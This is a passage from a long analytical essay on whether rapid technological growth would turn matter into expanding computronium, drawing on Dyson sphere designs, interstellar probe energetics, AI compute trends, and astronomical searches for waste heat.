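In 1997, the engineer Robert Bradbury proposed a design for the computer at the end of this process. His "matrioshka brain" builds on the Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and captures all its light. Bradbury nested several such spheres inside one another, like Russian dolls. The innermost sphere uses starlight to compute and gives off waste heat. The next sphere runs on that heat and gives off cooler heat of its own, and so on outward. The innermost sphere could be nearly as hot as the star, and the outermost almost as cold as the space between the stars.

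Under Landauer's principle, the cold outer spheres have an advantage because erasing a bit takes a tenth as much energy at 30 K as at 300 K. But cold surfaces give off little heat, so they have to be very large. To radiate away all the sun's power at 300 K, a sphere would need a radius 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the sun. At 30 K, it would need to be a hundred times wider, and a signal would take about two days to cross it. A matrioshka brain would therefore suit huge amounts of work that can be done in many places at once. For fast thinking, some writers prefer the smaller "Jupiter brain", which is about the size of a planet, so signals travel shorter distances.

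Sharma assumes that AI hardware in everyday use in 2026 performs 10¹² operations per joule. At that efficiency, the whole output of the sun would support 3.8 × 10³⁸ operations a second. This would match about 4 × 10²² human brains at his figure of 10¹⁶ operations a second each, although estimates of the brain's speed differ by a factor of a hundred. Outward growth could therefore provide enormous amounts of computation even if chips stopped becoming more efficient today.

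Sharma treats everything beyond a planet's energy budget as a thought experiment. Data centres used only about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024, and he concludes that computing today is limited by how people allocate energy, not by how much there is. Bradbury's design shows what people or machines might do with a star if they wanted one large computer, but it doesn't explain why they would want one.

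### Launching towards other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that a civilisation could launch probes towards every galaxy it could ever reach with about six hours of the sun's energy output. If they are right, the energy needed for travel would not stop a civilisation that already used its whole star from expanding further.

Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that could land on an asteroid, copy itself and build whatever else the colonists wanted. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed it would weigh 30 grams. An acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak, while a cautious 1980 design for a self-copying probe needed 500 tonnes. Fixed launchers at home would accelerate the probes, so each would carry only the fuel to slow down on arrival. Even so, a 30-gram replicator needs a nuclear-fission rocket of about 31 tonnes to stop from half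 the speed of light.

The first three columns below are their designs. The last two follow from the masses and speeds, if the launchers waste no energy.

| Engine for slowing down | Launch mass | Speed, as a share of light speed | Energy per probe (joules) | Probes from six hours of the sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 4.9 × 10²⁰ | 17 billion |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 9.0 × 10²⁰ | 9 billion |
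| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99% | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 3 trillion |

Armstrong and Sandberg were describing a civilisation that had already surrounded the sun with collectors, so it would have far more energy for this than people have today. At humanity's present rate of energy use, launching a single fission probe would take about nine months' worth of energy, while six hours of the sun's output would last 13 billion years. A summary on LessWrong, *what are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours*, adds that aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could reduce the energy needed a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

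The argument depends mostly on two assumptions: that people will eventually be able to copy anything that exists in nature, including self-reproduction and intelligence, and that they can automate any task they can perform. The replicator's weight also matters a great deal. If it weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the fuel and the launch energy would both be about 17 million times greater, and the energy needed would rise from six hours of the sun's whole output to more than 11,000 years of it. That would be a vast project for any civilisation, though still brief compared with the age of a galaxy.

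For their calculation, Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that humanity had a "collective burning desire" to colonise the universe. They thought such single-mindedness unlikely in practice, but expected a growing civilisation to have energy to spare. Their result supports the premise that more matter is available. It also strengthens the premise that nothing stops the expansion, because a small group with a small share of a star's energy could launch it. It does not show what the replicators would build when they arrived.

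### An industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, researchers at the nonprofit Forethought, describe how physical production might start to accelerate within decades, without interstellar travel. An intelligence explosion would happen in software, but transforming the physical world would also require machines that build more machines. They expect this to happen in three stages:

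1. AI tells human workers what to do, moment by moment, and spreads the best methods everywhere. They think this could increase physical output about tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers. Using today's physical technology, robots and their factories could together build a second set of robots and factories in about a year.
3. Machines get much smaller, until tiny ones can copy themselves in days or weeks, as some small organisms do.

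Moravec and Kurzweil mostly left out this link between clever software and the large-scale rearrangement of matter. It also answers part of More's objection that a superintelligence would have to work at the pace of people and companies, since the robots would eventually replace both. The stages support the premises that growth continues and that the economy takes in more matter and energy. They depend on nobody choosing to slow the process, and on mines, power stations and building sites keeping up with the factories.

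Davidson and Hadshar's argument concerns industry in general, so it doesn't show that the robots would mainly build computers rather than houses, ships or more robots. But if a robot economy's energy use doubled every year from humanity's present level, it would match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth after about 13 years and the sun's entire output after 44. Whatever the robots were building, they would have to slow down or leave the planet well before then.

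## The case that rapid growth need not produce expanding computronium

None of the three definitions of the singularity (by rate, by power or by a threshold of understanding) includes a claim about what happens to matter. None of the nine meanings Sandberg collected is about matter either. Someone can therefore accept any of these definitions and deny, without contradiction, that matter across space will become computers.

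A singularity is conceivable without expanding computronium. Suppose that programs in existing data centres improve their own software until they surpass people at every intellectual task. They make a century's worth of discoveries every month, and nobody can follow their reasoning even after years of explanation. This would meet all three definitions of a singularity without anyone building another computer.

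Suppose instead that people of ordinary intelligence work out the best possible design for a computer. They start with a million tonnes of these machines and increase the total by 0.1% a year, far more slowly than today's economy grows. Their computers would use up the asteroid belt after about 28,500 years. Computronium would have spread through the solar system without a singularity, because growth was slow, human minds directed it and everyone could understand it.

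These examples show only what the words mean. Smoke isn't part of the definition of fire, yet anyone who sees a fire should expect smoke. Rapid growth might lead to expanding computronium just as reliably, unless growth can continue without new matter, or those in charge want something else or decide to stop.

### Growth without new matter

Hutter distinguishes inward growth from outward growth. Inward growth stops when a fixed amount of matter has become computronium, and outward growth stops when no convertible matter is left within reach. Expanding computronium requires both, because outward growth alone could fill space with computers less efficient than computronium, and inward growth alone would produce computronium that doesn't expand.

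Computing could grow a great deal without expanding outward, since the energy efficiency of ordinary chips could still double almost nineteen times. Storage could grow even more. Sandberg cites a physical limit, the Bekenstein bound, which allows about 10⁴³ bits in a one-kilogram system a metre across. If a simulated mind and its surroundings took 10¹⁸ bits, as Moravec assumed, such a system could hold 10²⁵ of them. Nobody knows how to build anything close to this, but the bound shows that a civilisation wouldn't run out of room for information merely because it didn't expand.

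Hutter also observes that people explored outward for most of history and have only recently begun to explore inward, in virtual worlds. He attributes this to the freedom to design virtual worlds as people like and to the expense of reaching the remaining physical frontiers, the deep sea and space. The second reason could disappear if robots made space travel cheap.

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill classified intelligence explosions by what AI systems would have to improve. The last column of the table below relates their types to Hutter's two directions.

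| What AI improves | Effect on matter |
|---|---|
| Software only | Existing chips do more useful work |
| Software and chip design | Better chips replace old ones, which is inward growth |
| Software, chip design and the number of chip factories | More matter becomes chips, which is outward growth |

Only an explosion that depends on building more factories has to take in ever more matter. The other two types, however, might stall before they have much effect. Hutter thought an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power stayed fixed, even if algorithms improved. His doubt would not apply to better chips, which raise computing power without using more matter. Some evidence also suggests that progress can speed up without faster growth in hardware. METR found that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, though the company was still adding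 chips.

The division shows that an intelligence explosion could begin without expansion. It is weaker evidence that expansion wouldn't follow, because a company whose software does twice as much with each chip has more reason to buy chips.

### The light-speed limit

Expanding through space is a poor way to sustain rapid growth. Sandberg notes that if nothing travels faster than light, the volume a civilisation can reach after t years is at most 4πc³t³/3, where c is the speed of light. Between years 100 and 200, this limit grows by a factor of 2³ = 8, while a quantity that doubled every year would grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

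The percentage growth rate of t³ is 3/t, which falls steadily.

| Years since expansion began | Growth of volume per year | Years until it next doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 3% | 26 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 260,000 |

After 150 years, the volume of a sphere expanding at the speed of light is growing at 2% a year, an ordinary rate for a national economy. The true limit on growth is lower, because this calculation assumes that matter is spread evenly and that colonists can travel that fast. The nearest star beyond the sun is more than four light years away. Once the sphere is wider than the thickness of the Milky Way's disc, roughly a thousand light years, the number of stars inside it grows with the square of time rather than the cube.

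Expansion therefore can't sustain exponential growth, let alone growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. If a civilisation kept growing very fast for centuries, most of that growth would have to be inward or in something that needs little matter, such as knowledge or culture.

Rapid growth therefore doesn't imply expansion, but a civilisation might still expand. The volume within reach rises a thousandfold between years 100 and 1,000, and a civilisation that couldn't keep doubling might welcome that increase. But its fastest growth would already have ended, so it would need some other reason to want the matter.

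### Other things to do with matter

Bostrom's park benches are a silly example, but the point is serious because maximizing computation is also just one goal among many.

The best reply is that almost any goal amounts to computation. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, and that the capacity to process and store information is a good measure of how much value a civilisation could create. They argue that even if value lies in actions, an action that makes a difference changes information. They admit that their scenario would fail if a civilisation could turn energy into value without computing, and they ask whether physics limits how much value a kilogram of matter can hold.

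Their measure is too broad to establish that matter would become computers. Every physical change, including carving a statue, alters information, but a statue isn't a computer. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) gives the example of a civilisation whose final aim is to arrange matter into galaxy-sized works of art. Computers would be only a means for such a civilisation, as they would for the maker of park benches.

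Some goals also give a civilisation a reason to stop at a certain size. A message would take 326 million years to cross a supercluster of galaxies 100 megaparsecs wide, and the expansion of the universe will eventually carry clusters too far apart to communicate. Sandberg and colleagues point out that if value depends on contact, as shared knowledge does, there is little to gain from spreading much further than one supercluster. But a supercluster is still an enormous volume, and a civilisation that cared about the happiness of separate individuals wouldn't have this reason to stop.

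Nielsen thought that superintelligent machines might not compete with people for the same things, and noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. This is a fair objection to the idea that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, but a weaker one to Omohundro's argument, which requires only that extra resources be useful. Machines that kept to the surfaces of neutron stars would leave people alone, but they would still be expanding if they filled every neutron star in the galaxy.

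### City-states and empires

The astronomer Milan Ćirković doubts that advanced civilisations would want to expand across the stars. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) contrasts two models. An "empire-state" keeps spreading and using up resources over a large volume. A "city-state" stays compact and tries to use its resources more efficiently, because delays and noise in communication make a very large civilisation less efficient.

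His main argument concerns motives. Many people who expect minds to become software also explain human expansion by biology, since natural selection favoured ancestors who had many children and filled every available habitat. Software minds would have no genes to pass on, so Ćirković thinks they would lose the biological reasons for expansion. Digital worlds would also be easier to shape to one's wishes than physical ones. He accuses futurists of imagining new technologies while assuming that they would still serve Darwinian goals.

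But selection can occur without genes whenever things copy themselves, the copies resemble the originals, and some kinds leave more copies than others. Software meets these conditions at least as well as animals do, and copies much faster. Ćirković mentions the ease of copying as a reason to think that parenthood and kinship would change their meaning, but it is also why Hutter expects minds that seek resources to take over. Ćirković's argument works if something controls the copying.

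He also argues that travel between stars will probably always take substantial resources, and that war with anyone already living there would take far more. A civilisation that kept large forces for conquest would risk having its leaders turn them on its own citizens. Colonisation also raises ethical objections, because colonists could hardly exploit planets on a large scale without disturbing any life there. NASA changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft to avoid even a remote chance of contaminating Jupiter's moon Europa. The death of its star would not force a civilisation to leave either, because fusion converts less than 1% of a star's mass into energy, and the remnant's gravity could supply at least ten times as much.

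Ćirković considers history his weakest evidence. By his count, it contains no more than two dozen empires, compared with countless city-states. This count favours his argument partly because one empire can absorb many cities. For the same reason, a few expanding civilisations might matter more than many that don't expand.

Ćirković defines an advanced civilisation as one that uses all the energy of its home planetary system, and he treats using resources efficiently for computation as its central concern. His city-state might therefore turn the whole solar system into computronium and stop there. If he is right, most of the galaxy would remain untouched, but people who wanted to keep living on an ordinary Earth could still lose it.

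*Fermi's Paradox* (2009) relates this model to several others. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum, for example, argue that large-scale expansion between stars may be unsustainable, so advanced civilisations would remain compact or spread very slowly. The futurist John Smart goes further with his "transcension" hypothesis, in which civilisations keep moving their activity into smaller, denser and more efficient forms until they resemble black holes. This extreme inward growth might produce computronium, but the computronium would shrink instead of expanding. Smart's hypothesis makes the strong assumption that the advantages of efficiency would keep every significant actor from also expanding outward.

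### Growth that ends in collapse or restraint

Ćirković's city-states choose to stay small. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, argue that civilisations must either stop growing deliberately or collapse. They begin with a model of cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, in which population N follows

N′ = aN^β − bN

The first term represents what a city's resources let it add, and the second represents what it needs to maintain the people already there. The exponent β measures how much more productive people become in larger cities. It is around 1.2 for some measures, such as wages and patents. When β is above 1 and N is large, the first term dominates and N goes to infinity at a finite date, as in the growth equation with φ above 1.

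A city has to innovate before that date to escape collapse, and the time until the next crisis shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N^(β−1). With β at 1.2, the time between crises halves when the population grows 32-fold. A civilisation could in theory continue like this forever if it always innovated in time. If β rose above 2, perhaps because machines mostly dealt with other machines, the crises would speed up so much that infinitely many would fall within a finite time, and no civilisation could keep up.

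Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into one city, which will face the same problem. Its inhabitants might work out where they are heading and choose stability over growth, which Wong and Bartlett call a "homeostatic awakening". As smaller changes of course people have already made, they cite banning the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and cutting the number of nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to fewer than 14,000. The shift away from growth might also happen by accident, if virtual worlds absorbed most people's attention.

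Either outcome would end growth before a civilisation spread across the galaxy. This is almost the reverse of Kurzweil's forecast, since rapid growth would prevent the expansion. But the argument works only if equations for cities also describe planets, and Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that the only evidence for their hypothesis so far is the regularities that inspired it.

Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object to applying a pattern found in cities to whole civilisations. A pattern at one level often fails at another, and this one varies between cities. Crime rises faster than population in American cities, but more slowly in Indian ones, where the exponent averages 0.87. They also reinterpret the historical collapses that Wong and Bartlett mention. Babylon fell to the Persians, who reorganised its administration and went on using it,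 and human civilisation as a whole kept growing. Because a planet contains many societies at different stages, those that reach a crisis later can learn from those that reached it first.

World population left its hyperbolic curve without either a collapse or a collective decision to stop, so growth of this kind can end harmlessly. Yet the economy kept growing after population growth slowed, which suggests that a civilisation can give up one kind of growth and continue with another. Jackson and Criado-Perez's argument requires only a reasonable chance that some civilisations would keep growing, and they don't claim that most would.

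### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilisation might also leave matter alone because computing will take less energy later. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling as it expands.

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a society could think forever on a finite supply of energy by thinking more and more slowly as the universe cooled, and hibernating for longer and longer periods to get rid of its heat. If each equal amount of thinking took half as much energy as the one before, the total would never exceed 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units. Such a society would never need to take over another star, though it might choose to.

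Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman criticised the plan, and it fails if the accelerating expansion of the universe continues as expected. Sandberg and colleagues explain that space would then never cool below about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. At that temperature, each erasure uses as much energy as the last, so a finite store of energy eventually runs out.

A civilisation could still do far more computation by waiting for the universe to cool. The background temperature of space is now about 3 K. At the lowest temperature it will reach, in about 1.4 trillion years, a joule could erase roughly 10³⁰ times as many bits. The energy in the Earth's mass would then support more computation than the whole observable universe could today. Sandberg and colleagues therefore proposed that advanced civilisations may already exist but be waiting for the cold. They called this the "aestivation hypothesis", after the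 way some animals sleep through hot summers.

The practical gain would probably be smaller. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does, so further cooling stops helping with error correction. Reaching that temperature would take about 270 billion years, and each joule would then support some 300 million times as much computation as it does today.

The hypothesis is only a partial exception to expansion. Sandberg and colleagues note that some civilisations might be content to wait at home with the matter they have. But the ones in their scenario first spread over a large volume to secure raw materials, then go dormant and postpone their computing.

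Bennett and colleagues dispute the reason for waiting. They argue that erasing bits uses up order, and that one bit of order can erase one bit of error at any temperature. Suppose a civilisation has a hot object and a cold one. An engine running on the heat that flows between them can power the erasures, while the unwanted disorder goes into the cold object. Nothing has to go into the background of space, so its temperature doesn't matter. The engine can run until the two objects reach the same temperature, and the total number of erasures is the same whether it starts today or in a trillion years.

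Waiting would help only after the civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought it all to one temperature. It could then exploit the difference in temperature between that matter and the cooling background. Bennett and colleagues' formula gives 6.7 units of erasures if the background is a tenth as warm as the matter, and 992 if it is a thousandth as warm. A civilisation that used the difference as soon as it appeared would get almost nothing. The possible gain from waiting is another reason to seize as much matter as possible, even matter that is useless now. Bennett and colleagues think a more realistic model of the far future might remove this gain. But if they are right about the present, the physics of cold computing favours early expansion, and the aestivation hypothesis is not a reason for restraint.

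### Whether one expander is enough

All these reasons for restraint rely on every civilisation behaving alike. Sandberg and colleagues themselves object that one unusual civilisation, or a group within one, is enough to make any such explanation fail. Ćirković might be right about almost every civilisation, and computronium could still fill the galaxy if one exception decided to spread it. The objection applies even if expansion is irrational, since some minds may be irrational.

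How serious this is depends on whether the decisions are independent. If a thousand groups each independently had a 1% chance of launching self-copying probes, the chance that at least one did so would be more than 99.99%. If a single authority decided for all of them, the chance would be 1%.

Sandberg and colleagues therefore assume that civilisations can coordinate as what Bostrom calls singletons, in which a highest level of decision-making can settle internal conflicts. Such a civilisation could ban its members from launching self-copying probes, and could leave machines behind to enforce the ban against newcomers. The machines could be small and last a very long time, since slowly adding backup copies can give a system some chance of surviving indefinitely. Sandberg and colleagues also suggest that singletons might be expected because civilisations that can't coordinate may destroy themselves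 with powerful technology before they reach the stars.

Their answer is incomplete because a civilisation can police only the places that it or its machines have reached, so it would have to expand to stop others from expanding. Still, scattered monitoring stations are very different from a galaxy of computers. The ban would also have to last. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing each century, it would more likely than not fail within 100,000 years, and nobody could catch probes that had already left at close to the speed of light.

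For humanity's future, the question is whether a singularity on Earth would lead to expansion, whatever alien civilisations do. If many independent groups gain the means to launch probes and nobody restrains them, only one has to choose to expand. Rapid growth might well create those conditions, but it might also give one government or machine the power to prevent them. None of the definitions implies either outcome.

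### Predicting an unknowable future

Someone can't consistently believe both that the world past the threshold is unknowable and that it will consist of computronium. If it is unknowable, opponents of expansion can't know that civilisations will turn into city-states, collapse or go to sleep either.

Vinge avoided the contradiction. In the email discussion among Finney and colleagues, he wrote that the form of the world after superhuman intelligence was "not at all specified or restricted". He enjoyed speculating about it, but usually admitted first that he was in no position to do so.

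A believer in both claims might answer that the future's large-scale physical features are knowable even though its contents are not. Hutter takes roughly this position. He expects a society near the singularity to become incomprehensible to present-day people, but thinks some general aspects of it may be predictable. Hal Finney argued that insects successfully predict a few things about people, and he thought Hanson's reasoning about selection might be a prediction of this kind.

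This answer requires giving up the strong form of the threshold claim, but it is consistent with the mild one. It supports some predictions better than others. Physics implies that anyone who uses the sun's whole output must eventually give off about as much heat, whatever kind of mind they have and whatever they use the energy for. But physics doesn't imply that anyone will want that much energy, which depends on their goals or on competition between them.

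Selection can sometimes fill this gap without anyone understanding the minds involved. An economist can expect firms that lose money to disappear without knowing what they sell. But this works only if there are separate competitors that persist and pass on their traits. In the world Vinge imagined, minds merged and split, and losers continued as part of the winner, so there might be no such competitors. A prediction from selection therefore assumes something about how a society is organised internally, even though its contents are supposed to be unknowable.

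"Computronium" describes what matter does, not just how hot or dense it is. In Hutter's account, outsiders could measure the heat from an accelerated society, but he doubted they would still connect it with intelligence. A warm shell around a star might be a computer, a habitat, or the power supply for a work of art. To predict that it would be a computer, people would need to know something about what its builders wanted, and the more they could know about that, the less the singularity would be a threshold of human understanding.

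## What the growth of computing and the night sky show

The AI industry and the night sky both offer evidence about whether growth tends to go inward or outward. The industry's chips and electricity use show where its extra computing came from. Many stars are billions of years older than the sun, so if other civilisations had singularities and then spread, some have had plenty of time to rebuild matter on a scale that astronomers could see.

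### Better computers and more of them

*AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre had a capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,475,000.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for electrical power every ten months. Over 70 months at these rates, computing would double ten times and power seven times. About seven in every ten doublings of computing have therefore come from using more power, which is outward growth, and the rest from getting more computing out of each watt, which is inward growth. Each year, computing grew 3.3-fold, power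 2.3-fold and computing per watt 1.4-fold. The last figure matches the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year.

The industry as a whole looks similar to the largest site, which could be misleading on its own because companies might be concentrating their chips in fewer places. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a 2.6-fold rise in total computing capacity over a year. If efficiency rose by 40%, power must have risen about 1.9-fold, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the doublings. Power made up a larger share of the growth at OpenAI, which tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing grew around fourfold a year, so about four fifths of its doublings came from more power.

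How much of the growth was outward also depends on whether we count chips or electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, with 1.6 times as many chips each year and 1.6 times as much computing power per chip. Half of that growth was outward if we count chips. The share rises to about three quarters if we count electricity use, which doubled every year, because each new chip also drew more power than the one it replaced.

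These figures cover hardware alone. An Epoch AI newsletter essay from February 2026 estimates how quickly software improvements reduce the computing needed to train a model to a given level. Its best estimate is a tenfold reduction a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. When the software and hardware gains are combined, most of the growth is inward.

| What grows | Growth per year | From more power | From everything else | Outward share of doublings |
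|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing at the largest site | 3.3 times | 2.3 times | 1.4 times | 70% |
| Computing on all AI chips | 2.6 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 times | 65% |
| Capacity of all AI chips to run agents | 4.6 times | 1.9 times | 2.5 times | 41% |
| Training at the largest site, including better software | 33 times | 2.3 times | 14 times | 24% |

The third row uses Epoch AI's estimate for agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Capacity for this work grew much faster than raw computing, largely because newer chips suit it better. The last row is the least certain. The outward share would be 44% if software improved only twofold a year, and 16% if it improved fiftyfold.

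The division is also less clear than the table suggests, because some software improvements work only on large computers. The essay describes a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about a sixth as much computing as an older design to reach the same performance in a small training run. In a run thirty times larger, it needed a twenty-sixth as much. Some of the gain that researchers credit to better software may therefore have come from building bigger computers.

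Efficiency hasn't replaced expansion either. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that larger models and more customers still add more energy use than better chips and software save. This counts against the idea that an industry with plenty of room to grow inward wouldn't also grow outward. It doesn't show that the industry must expand to progress. Most of the progress in the last row would have been possible with a fixed power supply, unless the software gains depended heavily on scale.

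### One gigawatt beside the sun

Epoch AI recently estimated that Colossus 2's computing hardware has a power capacity of 1,246 megawatts. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from early November, put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037. It gave an 80% chance that any such estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Outward growth has barely begun, however much it has contributed to recent doublings. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, roughly 140 million times as much power as Colossus 2 can use. Above the atmosphere, a square of sunlight less than a kilometre on each side carries as much power as the whole site can use. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full power, which is one part in six million of the sunlight reaching the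 Earth.

If the largest AI data centre's power use doubled every ten months, it would match the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth after 27 doublings, or less than 23 years. But in two years it would need more power than the largest American plant can generate, which is about 7 gigawatts. Ostrovsky notes that companies could get round this by linking several sites. The limit on the national power supply would be harder to avoid. On current trends, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, compared with the average of 120 gigawatts that all American industry used in 2025.

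The trends cover a short period and have already changed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since, doubling every nine months. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI finds that the signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

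Inward growth is just as uneven. Epoch AI found that AI chip performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation. An analyst's conclusion about how much better chips matter would therefore depend on which of these periods they studied.

The computing industry's record shows that rapid growth can go outward while efficiency is still improving, but it covers about five years on one planet. Even a much longer record would mostly describe companies that sell to people. They build more data centres because customers pay for the output and because electricity is cheap compared with chips, so limited efficiency doesn't yet hold them back. Either condition could change. If chip efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, the 190-fold gain still available to ordinary silicon would run out in about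 16 years, and further growth would require outward expansion or a new kind of computer. Minds that weren't serving customers might not want the growth at all.

### Looking for waste heat

If other civilisations have existed, the night sky offers a longer record of technological growth than the history of computing. Over lunch in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the number of civilisations one might expect in such a large, old universe and the absence of any sign of them. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so colonists advancing at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in about a million years, less than a ten-thousandth of its age.

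Astronomers can look for such colonists without knowing their technology or goals. A civilisation that captures and uses starlight must give off nearly all of that energy as heat. Sunlight is brightest at a wavelength of about half a micrometre, in visible light. A room-temperature shell around the sun would glow at about 10 micrometres, in the infrared. The star would look too dim in visible light and too bright in infrared, and so would a galaxy full of such stars.

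In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues published a search for such galaxies, using data from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the whole sky in infrared. They examined about 100,000 galaxies, a thousand times as many as the only earlier search of this kind. None had a civilisation turning more than 85% of its starlight into heat at the wavelengths they studied. Only 50 were bright enough in infrared for the figure to exceed 50%, and dust around newborn stars could explain their brightness, since it also absorbs starlight and gives off heat.

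If the sample is representative, finding nothing in 100,000 galaxies means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 33,000 galaxies have been almost completely converted to computronium. This is strong evidence against the idea that most galaxies end up that way. The result probably can't be explained by expansion that is still in progress, because colonists travelling at half the speed of light would cross a galaxy like the Milky Way in about 200,000 years, and astronomers would be unlikely to see one partly filled.

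The search would have missed a good deal, however:

- A civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's starlight would be hard to tell from ordinary dust. One that used a single star, like Ćirković's city-states, would be invisible among billions of others.
- A shell at 30 K, like the outer layers of a matrioshka brain, would glow at about 100 micrometres. The longest wavelength that WISE observed was 22.
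- A civilisation that had collected matter but was waiting to use it, as in the aestivation hypothesis, might give off little heat.
- Light takes time to arrive. A galaxy 200 million light years away appears as it was 200 million years ago, and its civilisation may be younger than that.

Even a galaxy full of warm shells would be evidence only of outward growth, not of computronium, since their heat wouldn't show what the energy was used for.

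### Seven candidates

Astronomers can search for smaller projects by looking at individual stars. Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for partly built Dyson spheres in the Milky Way. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues reported a search of about five million stars, using measurements from WISE and two other surveys. They compared each star with models in which a structure at 100 to 700 K blocked 10 to 90 percent of the star's light. They then removed stars whose measurements had a more ordinary explanation, such as young stars still surrounded by dust and stars in front of glowing clouds.

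Seven candidates remained, all red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Suazo and colleagues wrote that natural explanations were possible and that further observations would be needed to determine whether any of the stars had Dyson spheres.

Those observations have mostly weakened the case for the candidates. Later in 2024, Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion checked the seven against radio surveys and found radio sources very close to three of them. Red dwarfs rarely give off detectable radio waves of that kind, but distant galaxies often do. Ren and colleagues proposed that dusty galaxies lay almost directly behind the stars, and that WISE, whose images are too blurred to separate the two, had recorded their infrared light together. In 2025 they published much sharper radio images of one of the three, candidate G. The source was so intense that it is almost certainly a distant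 galaxy with a giant black hole pulling in matter at its centre.

The search began with five million stars, so even if only one in a million had a suitable galaxy behind it, such coincidences would produce about five false candidates. Background galaxies may well also explain the four stars without a known radio source, since many dusty galaxies are faint in radio. However, this evidence does not rule out a structure around any of them.

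A separate search by Gabriella Contardo and David Hogg, also from 2024, used machine learning to predict how bright 4.9 million sunlike stars should be in infrared. It found 53 that were much brighter than predicted. The excess was typically between 0.5% and 10% of the star's total light, which is consistent with dust from collisions between rocky bodies. Any of these stars could be worth studying further, but none is good evidence of construction.

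### How expansion could leave the sky empty

In a 2021 paper, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Robin Hanson and three colleagues propose that civilisations expand very quickly, and that this is why people don't see them. They distinguish "loud" aliens, which spread, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent other civilisations from arising there, from "quiet" aliens, which do none of this.

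Hanson and colleagues try to explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early. If life has to pass through n very unlikely steps before it reaches something like humanity, the chance that it has passed them all rises with the n-th power of time. With six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance. Many stars will shine for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear long after today. They propose that no new civilisations can appear once loud ones have filled the universe, so any civilisation that arises by itself has to do so early.

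The model has three parameters: the number of hard steps, how often loud civilisations appear, and how fast they expand. The speed of expansion explains the empty sky. If a civilisation starts to expand a billion light years away, its light takes a billion years to reach Earth, and people can see it only from then until the colonists arrive. The table below ignores the expansion of the universe. Its last column gives the share of places from which colonists would already have arrived, out of all those from which light has had time to arrive since some starting date.

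| Speed of colonists, as a share of light speed | Years of warning from a billion light years away | Share of visible starting places whose colonists would already be here |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 billion | 13% |
| 80% | 250 million | 51% |
| 99% | 10 million | 97% |

If colonists were already here, humanity would never have evolved to look for them. People therefore live in a place that no colonists have reached, and if colonists travel at nearly the speed of light, they can be seen from almost no such place. Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

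This removes the contradiction between expansion and an empty sky, but the empty sky can't count as evidence for the model, because Hanson and colleagues used it to set the expansion speed. Their independent evidence is the puzzle about timing, which depends on disputed assumptions, such as whether planets around small, long-lived stars are as suitable for life as the Earth. The model could still be tested, because if colonists were slower and changed their surroundings only subtly, the edges of their territories should appear as huge circular arcs across the sky.

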